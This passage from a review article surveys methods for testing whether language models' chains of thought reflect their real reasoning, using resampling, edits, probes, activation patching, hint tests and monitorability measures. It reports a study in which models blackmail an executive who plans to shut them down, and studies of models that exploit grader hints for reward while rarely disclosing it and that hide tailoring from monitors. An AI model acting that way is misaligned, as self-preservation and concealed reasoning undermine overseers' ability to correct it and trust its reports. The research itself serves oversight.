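The choice of method also affects which kinds of sentence seem to matter. Calculations had the largest effect with forced answers, while plans and changes of mind had the largest effect with resampling. These results come from only 20 solutions by one 14-billion-parameter model to ten MATH problems, which the researchers chose because the model solved them between 25% and 75% of the time.

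Resampling, like Du and colleagues' measure, gives little weight to a calculation that the model would perform in any continuation, even if the answer depends on it. Leaving out reworded versions of the original step doesn't fix this, because a different sentence will often lead to the same number a line later.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) also check whether the removed idea reappears later in the new solution. If it does, they resample from that point, and they count the rounds needed until it no longer reappears. They call this count resilience. They then recalculate importance using only solutions that never contain the idea.

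They applied the method to a fictional scenario in which a model working as an email assistant learns that an executive plans to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Some models blackmail him. Their chains contain sentences such as "My primary goal is survival", which a reader might take for the motive. Those sentences disappeared after about one to four rounds. Removing them barely changed how often the models blackmailed him, with a divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that set out a plan mattered more. Before the researchers excluded ideas that returned, all kinds of sentence had looked about equally important.

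Macar and colleagues present this as a lack of evidence that self-preservation drove the blackmail and don't claim to have ruled it out. Their correction might also overstate some effects. A removed idea may not return because the new solution has already taken a different approach, and that change of approach, rather than the missing sentence, may have changed the outcome. The method also requires many samples. At 100 continuations per position, a chain of 144 sentences, the average in *Thought Anchors*, would need about 14,400 continuations.

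Resampling can also show whether an influence passes through the text. Macar and colleagues collected 40 chains in which a hint had led a model to a wrong answer but the reasoning didn't mention the hint. They copied longer and longer portions of each chain into a prompt without the hint and let the model finish. The model gave the hinted answer more often as the copied portion grew, and the increase was usually gradual, with no sudden jump at any one sentence. The answer therefore depended on the chain even though the chain didn't disclose the hint. The technique resembles activation patching, in which researchers copy a model's internal activations from one run to another.

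### How edits can mislead

The most familiar problem is that the model may correct the inserted mistake. Suppose Model A is given "18/3 = 7 packs", corrects the 7 to 6 in writing and answers £12. The test shows no dependence, although the model did all its work on the page, so chains look less important than they are. Newer models check their work more often, so measured dependence could fall over time simply because models catch more mistakes. Researchers can reduce this bias by reading the continuations and counting corrected errors separately. Forcing an immediate answer prevents written corrections, but the model may still correct the error internally.

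An edit can also fail because the same information appears elsewhere. If a chain gives the number of packs twice and the researchers change it once, the model can use the other copy, and the test again understates dependence. Zhao and colleagues' altered context is one remedy. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025), which tests models that reason about images, instructs the editing model to find every instance of the fact. If the answer then changes, it depended on the fact, but researchers can't tell which sentence supplied it. The question itself also often contains the fact, and editing the chain doesn't change it there.

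Unnatural text can bias a test in either direction. A model may ignore a sentence that doesn't fit, which hides dependence, or the sentence may disrupt the model and change its answer for reasons unrelated to the content. The slight loss of accuracy with strings of dots may be an example of such disruption. Researchers can check for this with an edit of similar size that leaves the meaning unchanged. If that edit changes the answer as often as a mistake does, the mistake's content is not the cause.

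Macar and colleagues measured this problem in the blackmail scenario and in a similar one about whistleblowing. They inserted sentences into the chains that expressed things such as doubt or ethical concerns. They wrote some of these sentences by hand or took them from other chains, and selected others from what the model itself produced at the point of insertion. The first group had almost no effect on the model's final action, while the second had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail.

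Handwritten and model-written insertions differed less in their immediate effects than in final outcomes. In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored 24.5% of handwritten insertions and 11.4% of its own, but it changed its plan about equally often, after 64.7% and 67.4%. Some of the difference in final outcomes may also come from content, since a sentence the model wrote for that context can be more specific than a stock expression of doubt. Even so, the experiment suggests that handwritten edits understate how much decisions like these depend on the written steps.

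Rereading has the opposite effect. It makes a chain look more involved in the original computation than it was, especially when the edit changes a sentence that states the answer. In their final prompt, Lanham and colleagues told the model to answer "given all of the above". A model that reads "7 packs" and "7 × 2 = 14" may answer £14 because that follows from the text, as a person marking the work might. Suppose Model B did this, even though it had taken its original answer from the key. Changing a step would then change its answer, although the original answer didn't come from those steps.

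### A score that combines edits with a critic

In July 2026, Shukla, Mishra and colleagues proposed a score for mathematical reasoning that combines an edit test with an external grader and needs no answer key (*A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models*). They define a silent failure as a right answer with invalid reasoning. In their example, a chain miscalculates the profit on an item as 55 − 40 = 10, then adds an unexplained "$5 adjustment" to reach the correct $15.

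The score has four parts, each between 0 and 1. P is a critic's assessment of the steps. S measures how well the chain supports the answer. C is the agreement among the answers in 16 fresh attempts, and D is the similarity of the reasoning in the attempts that gave the most common answer. S combines two kinds of evidence:

S = λe + (1 − λ)I,

where e is the critic's probability that the answer follows from the chain, I is the average success of the edits in moving the answer in the predicted direction, and λ sets the balance. For "7 packs" in place of "6 packs", the prediction would be a higher price. Recording it in advance prevents researchers from counting any change at all as a success.

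The total is 100 × P^a × S^b × C^c × D^d, where the weights a, b, c and d add up to 1. One bad result lowers a chain's total more than it would lower a plain average. With equal weights, for example, three parts at 0.9 and one at 0.1 give a total of about 52, whereas a plain average would give 70.

Strict rules on edits address some confounds. An edit may change only one claim and, by default, at most about a fifth of the step's tokens. It must read naturally, keep units and names consistent, and not reveal the expected answer. A program or two independent models must approve it before anyone sees its effect. If fewer than two edits pass, the system gives no score. Shukla and colleagues calculate that if each candidate edit has a 55% chance of approval, this would happen 42.5% of the time with three candidates and 13.1% with five. They also warn that a model could repeat a claim in several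 forms so that edits appear to have no effect, and suggest merging duplicate claims before choosing what to edit.

The paper plans a study of 2,400 responses but reports no results. The design also has a weakness as a test of dependence, because the model reading the edited chain must come from a different family than the model that wrote it. This rule is meant to stop models from sharing each other's errors. In the pen example, such a reader would see "7 packs" and answer £14 whether Model A or Model B had written the chain, unless it also had the leaked key. The edits therefore measure what the text supports, and Shukla and colleagues themselves limit the score to agreement within the transcript. To test dependence, researchers would have to give the edited chain back to the model that wrote the original.

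## What do the model's internal activations show?

When researchers edit a model's chain of thought, the model may correct the edit or follow it as any reader would. Researchers with the model's weights can instead leave the text alone and study its internal activations. Outside researchers can't do this with leading companies' closed models, so almost all the evidence comes from open-weight models, many of them small.

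### Probes, steering and patching

A Transformer's activations form a long list of numbers for each token. Each layer reads the list and adds to it, and when the model writes a later token, it can use the lists from all earlier tokens. A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns to predict something from one list by computing a probability, σ(w·x + b), where x is the list and w and b are learned weights. Suppose researchers gave Model A from the pen example thousands of pricing questions and trained a probe, at the last token of each question, to predict whether the answer would exceed £10. If the probe worked on new questions, the activations would contain information about the answer before the model wrote its first step.

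A probe's success wouldn't show that the model used the information the probe found. Model A might compute a rough estimate of the price as it reads the question, then calculate the answer from its written steps without using that estimate. The question might also contain clues, such as a large number of pens, that let a probe predict the answer before the model has computed it.

To test whether a model uses the information in its activations, researchers change the activations and observe the output. In steering, they add a multiple of a fixed vector v to the activations x, giving x + αv. Often v is the difference between the average activations in two groups, such as questions the model answers with yes and with no. In activation patching, they copy activations from a run on one input into a run on a slightly different input. If the output changes as predicted, and an arbitrary change of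 the same size has much less effect, the model uses something that the intervention altered. A failed intervention is weaker evidence, because researchers may have changed the wrong layer or position.

Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, found that probes could read the carries in addition problems from the activations of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model, but interventions didn't show that the model used this information. In 27 + 35 = 62, the units carry a 1 into the tens. If the model relied on what the probes read, switching that carry to 0 should turn 62 into 52. Steering along the probes' directions didn't control the digits in this way, and patching never produced the predicted answer in 64 pairs of problems. A method that learns which part of the activations to swap succeeded in at most 12.5% of pairs. The model may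 spread the carry over many places, or the interventions may have missed the right ones. The written carries did affect the fully trained model. Blocking its access to them disturbed its later predictions more than blocking randomly chosen statements did.

### Patching a stated step

A patch can also change the model's output without transferring the content of any particular reasoning step. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) copied activations from chain-of-thought runs on 32 arithmetic word problems. Even activations from a different question moved the model's output towards the one it gave with a chain of thought, though less than activations from the same question did. A stricter test is to predict the exact new answer after a patch. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane designed a task that makes this possible in *Are Stated Reasoning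 Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026).

Their questions use made-up names, so the model can't answer from memory. For example, the model might be told that the guard of Mervo is Grunkum, the tutor of Grunkum is Daxel and the tutor of Tolvin is Pesh, then asked for the tutor of Mervo's guard, which takes two lookups, or hops. The model writes "Step 1: Grunkum" and "Step 2: Daxel", and answers Daxel. The researchers also run the model on a prompt in which Mervo's guard is Tolvin, and save the activations as it writes "Tolvin". In the original run, they then replace the activations at "Grunkum" with the saved ones, without changing the visible text. The patch counts as a success only if the model now answers Pesh, since any other new answer might mean that the patch had merely disrupted the model.

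The researchers wrote 250 questions with two to six hops and patched each step in turn. The results come from the 224 questions that Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, answered correctly in the required format.

| Intervention on Qwen3-4B | Predicted new answer |
|---|---|
| Patch the stated step | 76.9% |
| Patch a random position instead | 11.3% |
| Patch the source fact in the prompt | 83% |
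| Edit the text of the step | 88.2% |

About three-quarters of the stated steps therefore supplied content that the model went on to use. Patching the source fact gives a rough upper limit on the method's effect, because the model then writes a new chain from the altered fact. Patching the stated steps had about 93% of that effect (the paper gives 96%, which doesn't match its own percentages). These figures are for layer 8 of 36. From layer 20 on, patches had no effect, presumably because later tokens get the name from lower layers.

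Text edits produced the predicted answer more often than patches did. Only the text edit worked in 111 cases, and only the patch worked in 14. The gap was 20.2 percentage points on two-hop questions and 6.6 points on six-hop questions. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how much answers depend on stated steps, especially on easy questions, and they recommend treating its scores as upper bounds on that dependence.

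Part of the gap may instead come from patches that don't work fully. Text edits have a larger effect than even the patch on the source fact, which suggests that patching misses some real effects. A patch at layer 8 leaves the original name in earlier layers, where later tokens can still attend to it. If the two names differ in length, the patch also covers only part of the name. The true rate may well lie between the two results.

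The smaller Qwen3-1.7B answered only 120 questions correctly in the required format. On those, 54.8% of patches were hits, and the rate fell from 68.4% with two hops to 29.7% with six. Qwen3-4B stayed between 75% and 79% at every number of hops. The researchers take this to mean that the weaker model's stated steps become mere narration as problems get harder. But a hit also requires the model to complete the remaining lookups from the new name, and a weak model may depend on a step and still fail at a later lookup. Text edits also require those lookups, and their hit rate stayed only 9 to 19 points above the rate for patches, so it must have fallen considerably too. Failed lookups probably explain much of the decline, though not the gap between the two methods.

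The task is artificial, and its instructions require the model to state every intermediate name, which makes the model more likely to use its steps. About a quarter of the patches changed the last step, which the model only had to copy into its answer. The study covers two small models from one family, so the results may not hold for mathematics, code or larger models.

### Answers that precede the steps

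In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) looked for a model's final answer in its activations before it began its chain of thought. They tested five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, trained to follow instructions but not to reason at length. Each question had two possible answers, such as whether a sentence about a soldier with an iPhone at Iwo Jima contained an anachronism. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the researchers trained probes on the activations at that final colon to predict the answer the model would give after its chain of thought.

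They scored the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. These are the results for Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, with the effect of replacing its chain with an ellipsis in the last column:

| Task | Accuracy without chain | Accuracy with chain | Probe AUC | Answers changed by removing the chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
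| Anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 | 2% |
| Social norms | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 | 0% |
| Sports | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 | 52% |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 | 20% |

On anachronisms and social norms, the chain added almost nothing to accuracy, and the probes predicted the answer almost perfectly. On logical deduction, the chain helped most and the probe was weakest, which fits a model that works out the answer as it writes. On the sports task, the probe was nearly as good as the best, but without the chain the model changed about half of the answers it had originally got right. So a strong probe result shows that the activations contain clues to the final answer, but it doesn't prove that the model has already settled on that answer.

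The models didn't need their reasoning chains on the anachronisms task, but when the researchers substituted a chain that argued for the wrong answer, every model changed more than half of its answers.

The researchers then steered the models away from their correct answers by adding the probe's direction to the activations at every token the models wrote. For every model and task, this changed more answers than adding a random direction of the same size. Random directions also changed some answers, because a badly disrupted model guesses, and a guess between two options differs from the original answer half the time.

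Steering often changed the model's written reasoning as well as its answer. In one case, a model judging a sentence about Lionel Messi stated a true premise and answered correctly before steering. After steering, it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and reached the opposite answer. The researchers call such invented support confabulation. In other cases, the premises stayed true but the conclusion didn't follow from them. One steered model repeated that limes were the cheapest fruit, then called the statement "Limes is the cheapest" implausible.

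In a sample of 200 chains with changed answers, however, a judge model counted only 47 confabulations, or coherent false stories. It classified 108 others as having both false premises and an unsupported conclusion, and 40 as having true premises and an unsupported conclusion. Strong steering damages reasoning in general, which probably accounts for many of the 108.

The researchers also kept steering while the model wrote its final answer, so the steering may have directly pushed the choice of "yes" or "no". Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim to have altered a decision that the model made before its chain. Stopping the steering just before the final answer would help separate the two explanations.

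The researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-OSS 20B, a model trained to reason at length. Its probes were considerably weaker on every task except anachronisms, and even on that task steering barely changed the answers. The researchers suggest that such models make more of their decisions within the chain of thought.

Reasoning models can lean towards an action before they write anything. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) studied whether Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B would call an external tool, such as a search function. Probes on the activations before the first reasoning token predicted this decision with an AUC above 0.9 for both models on two sets of questions. At the strongest setting, steering the activations changed between 11% and 79% of decisions, while steering with a direction from an unrelated true-or-false task changed none.

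In one example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" and the only tool available could set the volume. Qwen3-4B originally answered that it couldn't play music. When steered towards tool use, it argued that the user wanted the song, so the right action was to set the volume to 100. On one set of questions, two judge models agreed on how to classify 58 of the decisions that changed when Qwen3-4B was steered this way. In 53 of those 58, the model had made up facts or user wishes to justify the call.

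Some of the effect of steering seems to pass through the written reasoning. On the same questions, steering towards a tool call changed 62% of Qwen3-4B's decisions when the model reasoned first and 29% when it didn't. If the steering had acted only on the final choice, reasoning first should have made little difference. But Esakkiraja and colleagues applied the steering throughout the text, so a longer text also meant more steering.

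### When a model settles on its answer

Researchers can also follow an answer as it forms during the chain. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reasoning Theater* with two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. Linear probes on single tokens failed, so they used a probe that combines activations from all the tokens so far. They compared its predictions with those of a judge model, which was given the same part of the chain and had to determine whether the text had indicated an answer yet.

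On MMLU-Redux, which has exam questions that mostly require recall, the probe predicted the final answer well from the start of the chain, long before the text indicated it. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, the probe and the judge both started near chance, and with DeepSeek-R1 they improved at almost the same rate. The same model can therefore write out reasoning after it has effectively settled on an answer to an easy question, and use its chain to work towards the answer to a hard one.

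In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) tried to find the sentence at which a model settles on its answer. They used Lanham and colleagues' truncation test, but measured p_i, the model's confidence after sentence i in the answer it eventually gives. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise in confidence, p_i − p_{i−1}. If the confidence after successive sentences were 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.85, 0.88 and 0.90, the boundary would be the fourth sentence.

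The researchers tested three recent reasoning models on mathematics, logic and science questions. They kept only chains that clearly helped the model, which excluded the easiest questions. In chains by gpt-oss-20b on competition mathematics, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so the model usually settled on an answer abruptly. The boundary came after 43% to 68% of the chain for gpt-oss-20b, depending on the set of questions, but after only 13% to 23% for Google's gemma-4-26B-A4B-it. Before the boundary, models often held a different answer with some confidence and then dropped it.

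The researchers trained probes on one set of mathematics problems to recognise the boundary from activations alone, so that a program could stop the chain there. The probes also worked fairly well on logic puzzles and science questions. Stopping at the detected point would have removed up to 55% of a typical chain. Stopping early lowered accuracy for gpt-oss-20b, although the abstract describes the effect on performance as negligible. On the mathematics problems, stopping at the first signal saved 39% of the tokens and kept 89% of the original accuracy. Waiting for five signals in a row saved 26% and kept 98%. On logic puzzles, stopping early saved only 6% of the tokens, and accuracy fell from 97% to 86%.

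### Idle steps or checks?

Scalena and colleagues call the steps after the boundary epiphenomenal, meaning that they accompany the answer without affecting it. To test this, they changed numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning chains on AIME 2025 problems. When they changed 20% of the numbers, the model kept its answer in 95% of cases if the changes came after the boundary and in 61% if they came before it. When they changed half of the numbers, it kept its answer in 72% and 27% of cases, respectively.

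The steps before the boundary clearly matter more, but the later ones still have some influence, since damaging half of their numbers changed 28% of the answers. The design of the comparison also favours the researchers' conclusion. They left the early steps intact when they damaged the later ones, but when they damaged the early steps, they removed the later ones, which might have helped the model recover.

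Another problem is that the finding that steps after the boundary don't change the answer is partly true by definition. The boundary falls where the model's confidence in its final answer rises most. Suppose a model settles on £15 for the pens, then checks its work near the end and changes the answer to £12. Its confidence in £12 rises most during the check, so the boundary falls there and the check counts as reasoning that mattered. A check can fall after the boundary only if it leaves the answer unchanged. However, the researchers also found that after the boundary, confidence never fell below the midpoint between its starting and final values, which shows that the model did not seriously waver.

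Confirming a correct answer doesn't change it, so we need to know how often checks correct wrong answers. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined what eight reasoning models wrote after first reaching an answer to a mathematics problem. More than 90% of these later passages kept the same answer, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The later text took up 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. If a model's first answer is right 80% of the time, a two-point gain means that checking corrects a net tenth of its errors. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 corrected five failed answers after checking them, and all five corrections concerned formatting.

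Checks on intermediate steps seem to have more effect. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) found that models checked individual steps about 19 times per chain and their final answer about six times. When a model corrected a step, the new version was more likely than the old one to be right and to be used in reaching a correct answer. Even so, *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) found that roughly 85% to 95% of rechecks only confirmed earlier work.

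Checks that only confirm an answer may still respond to real uncertainty. Boppana and colleagues separated DeepSeek-R1's chains on exam questions by whether the probe was at least 90% confident throughout. In those chains, the model reconsidered, backtracked or announced a realisation in 2.0% of steps, compared with 4.5% in the others. The rates should have been similar if the model wrote such steps only out of stylistic habit. But the researchers found no consistent link between when a model wrote them and when its internal confidence shifted.

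A grader that reads only the text would struggle to tell which checks matter. Scalena and colleagues found that sentences beginning with words such as "wait" and "but" were about as common after the boundary as before it. They also caution that later steps could serve purposes their test can't detect, such as adjusting the model's confidence or preparing for follow-up questions. A more direct test would be to plant an error in an answer just before the model checks it, then compare how often the model corrects the error with and without the checking steps.

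Steps that do little for the current answer may also be useful for training. Kang and colleagues trained two models on chains that stopped at the first candidate answer and on chains that continued to the sixth, using the same total number of tokens. Training on the longer chains made the models about four percentage points more accurate. Nearly all of that gain came from better first answers, and only 0.3 points came from later corrections.

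## Do models disclose what swayed their answers?

Researchers use edits and probes to test whether an answer depends on the written steps. They can also test whether the steps include what the answer depends on, by planting an influence in the prompt, confirming that it changes the answer, and looking for it in the chain of thought. This second test requires no access to activations and no edits to the model's text, so outside researchers can run it on closed commercial models too.

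### The hint test

Researchers ask a multiple-choice question twice, once as it stands and once with a cue that points to one option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C". They keep the cases in which the model chose something else without the cue and C with it. The disclosure rate is

D = (switches to the hinted option in which the chain credits the cue) / (all switches to the hinted option).

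Running a model without a cue helps show whether the cue changed its answers. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, told a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that an expert endorsed a wrong option. The model chose that option on 112 of 398 questions, but it had answered only 48 of those 112 correctly without the cue. It had answered the other 64 incorrectly, and may sometimes have picked the same wrong option.

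Researchers also have to decide what counts as disclosure, and the rates vary with the classifier they use. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) counts a chain as disclosing a cue only if it gives the cue as a reason for the answer, so "The professor suggests C, but let me work it out" would not qualify. In their study of patient records, Bürger and colleagues had a judge model separate details that the chain used from details it only mentioned, because models often restate the whole record before reasoning.

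Some answers would have changed without any cue, since models choose their words partly at random. Suppose a model switches to the hinted option on 240 of 1,000 questions and credits the cue in 72 of those chains. The raw disclosure rate is 72/240, or 30%. The researchers then run the same questions again without the cue, and the model moves to the same options on 40 of them. By the formula that Bürger and colleagues used for the thyroid diagnoses, the cue accounts for at least R = (240 − 40)/240, or about 83%, of the switches. They divide the disclosure rate by this share and cap the result at 1:

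corrected score = min(1, D/R) = 0.30/0.83 ≈ 0.36.

This is the same as dividing the 72 disclosures by the 200 switches that chance doesn't explain.

The corrected score favours the model because the cue may also have influenced some of the 40 answers that could have occurred by chance. If so, the model disclosed the cue's influence in a smaller share of the affected answers than the score indicates. Bürger and colleagues also point out that a model could get a perfect score by calling every detail in its prompt influential.

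A system can even score 100% without any change in how its model explains itself. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) proves this for a wrapper around the model. If the model's explanation doesn't credit a hint, the wrapper removes the hint and has the model answer again, so the only hinted answers left are those that credit the hint. The proof assumes that the wrapper always recognises such credit and that the model's answers don't vary at random. The wrapper would protect users from undisclosed hints, but its score doesn't measure how open the underlying model is.

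### The first results

The method goes back to Turpin, Michael and colleagues' *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), the 2023 team added biases to prompts for BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. In some prompts the answers to the worked examples followed a positional pattern, and in others an authority figure seemed to favour an answer. These biases systematically changed the models' answers, but the chains of thought never mentioned them.

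Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) applied the test to models trained to reason at length, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They used exam questions from MMLU and graduate-level science questions from GPQA, with six types of hint:

- an opinion for the model to agree with (sycophancy)
- an earlier answer for it to stay consistent with
- a visual pattern that marked one option
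- an answer in the question's metadata
- an opportunity to exploit the grader
- information framed as unethically obtained

According to Young, when hints had changed the models' answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

Further training that rewarded correct outcomes raised disclosure modestly before the gains levelled off. Chen and colleagues also studied training that led models to exploit hints for reward. The models used the hints increasingly often but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Rewarding only the answer encourages a model to use such a hint without encouraging it to disclose that use.

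### Models of 2026

Young repeated the test with 12 open-weight reasoning models, using the same six types of hint on 498 questions. The hints changed 10,276 answers, about 29% of the hinted runs. Disclosure rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size. Most of these rates are higher than those from 2025, but Young used different models and a different procedure for classifying chains of thought, so the comparison is weak evidence of progress.

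In Young's study, models disclosed consistency hints least often (35.5%), followed by sycophancy hints (53.9%). Young had expected them to be least open about metadata and grader exploits. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* found a different order in three small models without special training in reasoning. They hardly ever mentioned metadata or visual marks but were somewhat more likely to credit a professor. It therefore seems unsafe to assume that models generally find any type of hint easy or hard to disclose.

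Young also searched for keywords and found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning chains but only 28.6% of the final answers. He suggests that models recognise the hint's influence internally and suppress it in their answers. The keyword counts don't establish that, because a word such as "professor" shows that the chain refers to the hint, not that the model took it as a reason, and final answers normally leave out much of the reasoning.

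In most hint tests, the cue is in the user's message, but a model working as an agent may find one in an email or a search result. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, studied this difference in 15 open-weight models, the largest with 1.6 trillion parameters. In one scenario, a user asks about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The cue to the user's politics is either a short summary or raw material such as browsing history, and it appears either in the user's message or in a tool's output. A model counts as disclosing the cue's influence only if its chain of thought states an intention to tailor the answer to the user's preference.

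All 15 models disclosed less when the cue came from a tool than when it came from a user message, and less when they had to infer the preference from raw material. The gap between user messages and tools ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Misunderstanding the cues probably doesn't explain these results, because in a separate check on 11 of the models, each identified the user's side more than 80% of the time.

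For a monitor, the share of all answers that contain hidden tailoring may matter more than the disclosure rate. If f is the share of cued answers that follow the preference and v is the share of those that disclose it, the rate of hidden tailoring is f(1 − v). A model that follows the cue half the time and discloses this in 60% of those cases has a rate of 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%. Gema and colleagues found more hidden tailoring with tools than with user messages in every model. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed this difference by at most 7 percentage points.

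Some answers will match the user's preference by chance, because each issue has two sides. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by using only scenarios in which the model took no firm position without the cue, but they didn't subtract the chance matches that remained, so their disclosure rates are probably a little too low. The comparison between tools and user messages is safer, because the models followed the cue at similar rates in every condition, between 43% and 58%.

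### Using every step and omitting the cue

A model with a low disclosure rate may still base its answers on its written steps. Suppose a prompt about the 18 pens, which cost three for £2, adds that a professor thinks the answer is £18. A model writes "each pen costs about £1, and 18 × 1 = 18", and answers £18. It doesn't mention the professor, but without the cue it would have written "18/3 = 6 packs" and answered £12. If a researcher changes the written price per pen to £2, the model answers £36. The answer depends on every written step, and the cue changed the answer by changing the first one.

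In real models, some of the effect of unmentioned hints passes through the chain of thought. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* found this using causal mediation analysis, which separates the part of an influence that passes through an intermediate stage from the part that bypasses it. Macar and colleagues saw the same when they copied parts of hinted chains into prompts without the hint.

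A chain of thought that mentions a cue shows that the model acknowledged it, but the cue may not have affected the answer in the way the chain describes. In Li, Ma and colleagues' experiment, 73% of a selected set of chains mentioned the cue, an expert's opinion, as a consideration. The researchers then ran seven activation-patching tests but found no small part of the model that controlled the cue's effect. They don't conclude that the chains were unfaithful, and it remains unknown whether the cue acted as the chains describe.

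### Is omission misreporting?

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* objects that the hint test counts incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A Transformer's computation is spread over many components, so any short account in words must leave most of it out. A chain of thought that doesn't mention the professor's hint may still accurately describe the reasoning it includes.

To test this, the paper sampled 128 chains for each question and kept the n chains that ended in the hinted answer. If c of them disclose the hint, the chance that at least one of k randomly chosen chains does so is

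faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k chains from n. The reasoning is that more samples should eventually produce a disclosure if the model merely tends to leave the hint out, but shouldn't help if its chains are truly unfaithful. With the professor hint, Google's gemma-3-4b-it reached almost 0.9 at k = 16. The other two models stayed below 0.5, and extra samples made little difference with metadata or visual marks.

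The score rises with k even if no individual chain becomes more likely to disclose the hint. If 4 of 40 chains disclose it, faithful@1 is 0.10 and faithful@16 is about 0.88. The result for gemma does show that the model disclosed the hint in some chains for nearly every question, rather than in every chain for a few questions and in none for the rest. But it doesn't support the abstract's suggestion that tight token limits cause much of the apparent unfaithfulness, because the experiment increased the number of chains, not their length. Chen and colleagues found that chains that omitted the hint were longer than those that disclosed it, so lack of space can't be the whole explanation.

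The objection is right about the word "unfaithful", because leaving a hint out of the chain doesn't show that any written step is false or unused. Whether the omission matters depends on what the reader needs to know. A pupil learning how to price pens loses little if the steps are correct but the chain doesn't mention that a professor endorsed £12. For someone deciding whether a model judges loan applications fairly, an unmentioned influence may be the most important fact about the decision, even if everything in the chain is true.

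### Are hints too artificial?

Hints such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C" are rare in ordinary questions, and a model may treat them as a test. But researchers have found similar omissions without planting hints. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes an automated search for factors that systematically influence a model's decisions but that its chains of thought never cite as justification. The search found such a factor, for example, in Claude Sonnet 4's decisions on loan applications. The paper cautions that whether such a factor is improper depends on the task.

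The influence can also come from the model's own preferences. *Value Leakage* (2026) includes a task in which Claude Opus 4.8 had to choose between activities at random but favoured those it preferred. If a model picks its preferred activity 70 times in 100 and the other 30 times, the method's count of biased choices is the difference, 40. In its raw chains, the model sometimes noted that it couldn't choose truly at random, but it never admitted the bias. Summaries of those chains did contain some admissions. Some companies release summaries instead of the raw text, and a disclosure rate measured on summaries may not hold for the raw chains.

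These results and the patient records that Bürger and colleagues used make it unlikely that artificial hints created the problem. Gema and colleagues found that models disclosed cues most often when they appeared in the user's message, which is where most hint tests put them, so artificial tests may make models look more open than they are in ordinary use. The size of the problem in ordinary use is harder to estimate, because a rate from one set of planted cues may not apply to another.

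### From disclosure to monitorability

In *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025), Guan, Wang and colleagues shifted the question to monitorability, which they define as "a monitor's ability to accurately predict a specified property of an agent's actions" (quoted by Bürger and colleagues). The monitor, which may be a person or another model, can draw conclusions from anything in the chain, so it doesn't need an explicit admission. If Model B in the pen example wrote "this agrees with the sheet", a monitor might suspect a leaked key even though the chain never says the answer came from one.

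*The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) uses six of their evaluations, which are of three kinds:

| Kind of test | What the monitor has to predict |
|---|---|
| Intervention | Whether a change to the prompt influenced the response |
| Process | Which steps the model used, such as the theorems in a proof |
| Outcome | A property of the response, such as a false claim to have finished a task that lacked necessary information |

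Intervention tests are similar to the hint test. Guan and colleagues score how often the monitor detects an influence, corrected for chance as in the worked example, and how often it correctly reports no influence. A monitor that reports an influence every time would do badly on the second score. Bürger and colleagues omit the second score because these experiments rarely prove that a factor had no influence. For example, a patient's age might not affect how often the model's diagnosis is correct but still affect which wrong diagnoses it gives.

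In these evaluations the monitor reads the chain without the final answer. Li, Ma and colleagues' results illustrate why this is useful. Their monitor, GPT-5.4, saw the chain, the model's answer and the correct answer, and correctly identified whether the expert's opinion had changed the answer in all 22 cases of a balanced set. But a simple rule based only on the final answer did equally well, because the model chose the hinted option in every changed case and the correct option in every other case. The perfect score therefore doesn't show that the chain helped the monitor.

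A monitorability score also depends on the monitor's competence, so a better monitor could raise it without any change in the chains. Li, Ma and colleagues gave three OpenAI models some code, another model's analysis of its security, and a reference answer, and had them vote on whether the analysis was correct, partially correct or incorrect. On analyses by the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, their verdict matched the human label 42% of the time, while calling every analysis correct would have matched 53%. They unanimously accepted a false claim that stray null characters, which mark the end of a piece of text, could make a program write past its allotted memory. This couldn't happen because the functions in question all stop at the same null character. Two people with the same information agreed with each other moderately well, which suggests that the models used the evidence poorly.

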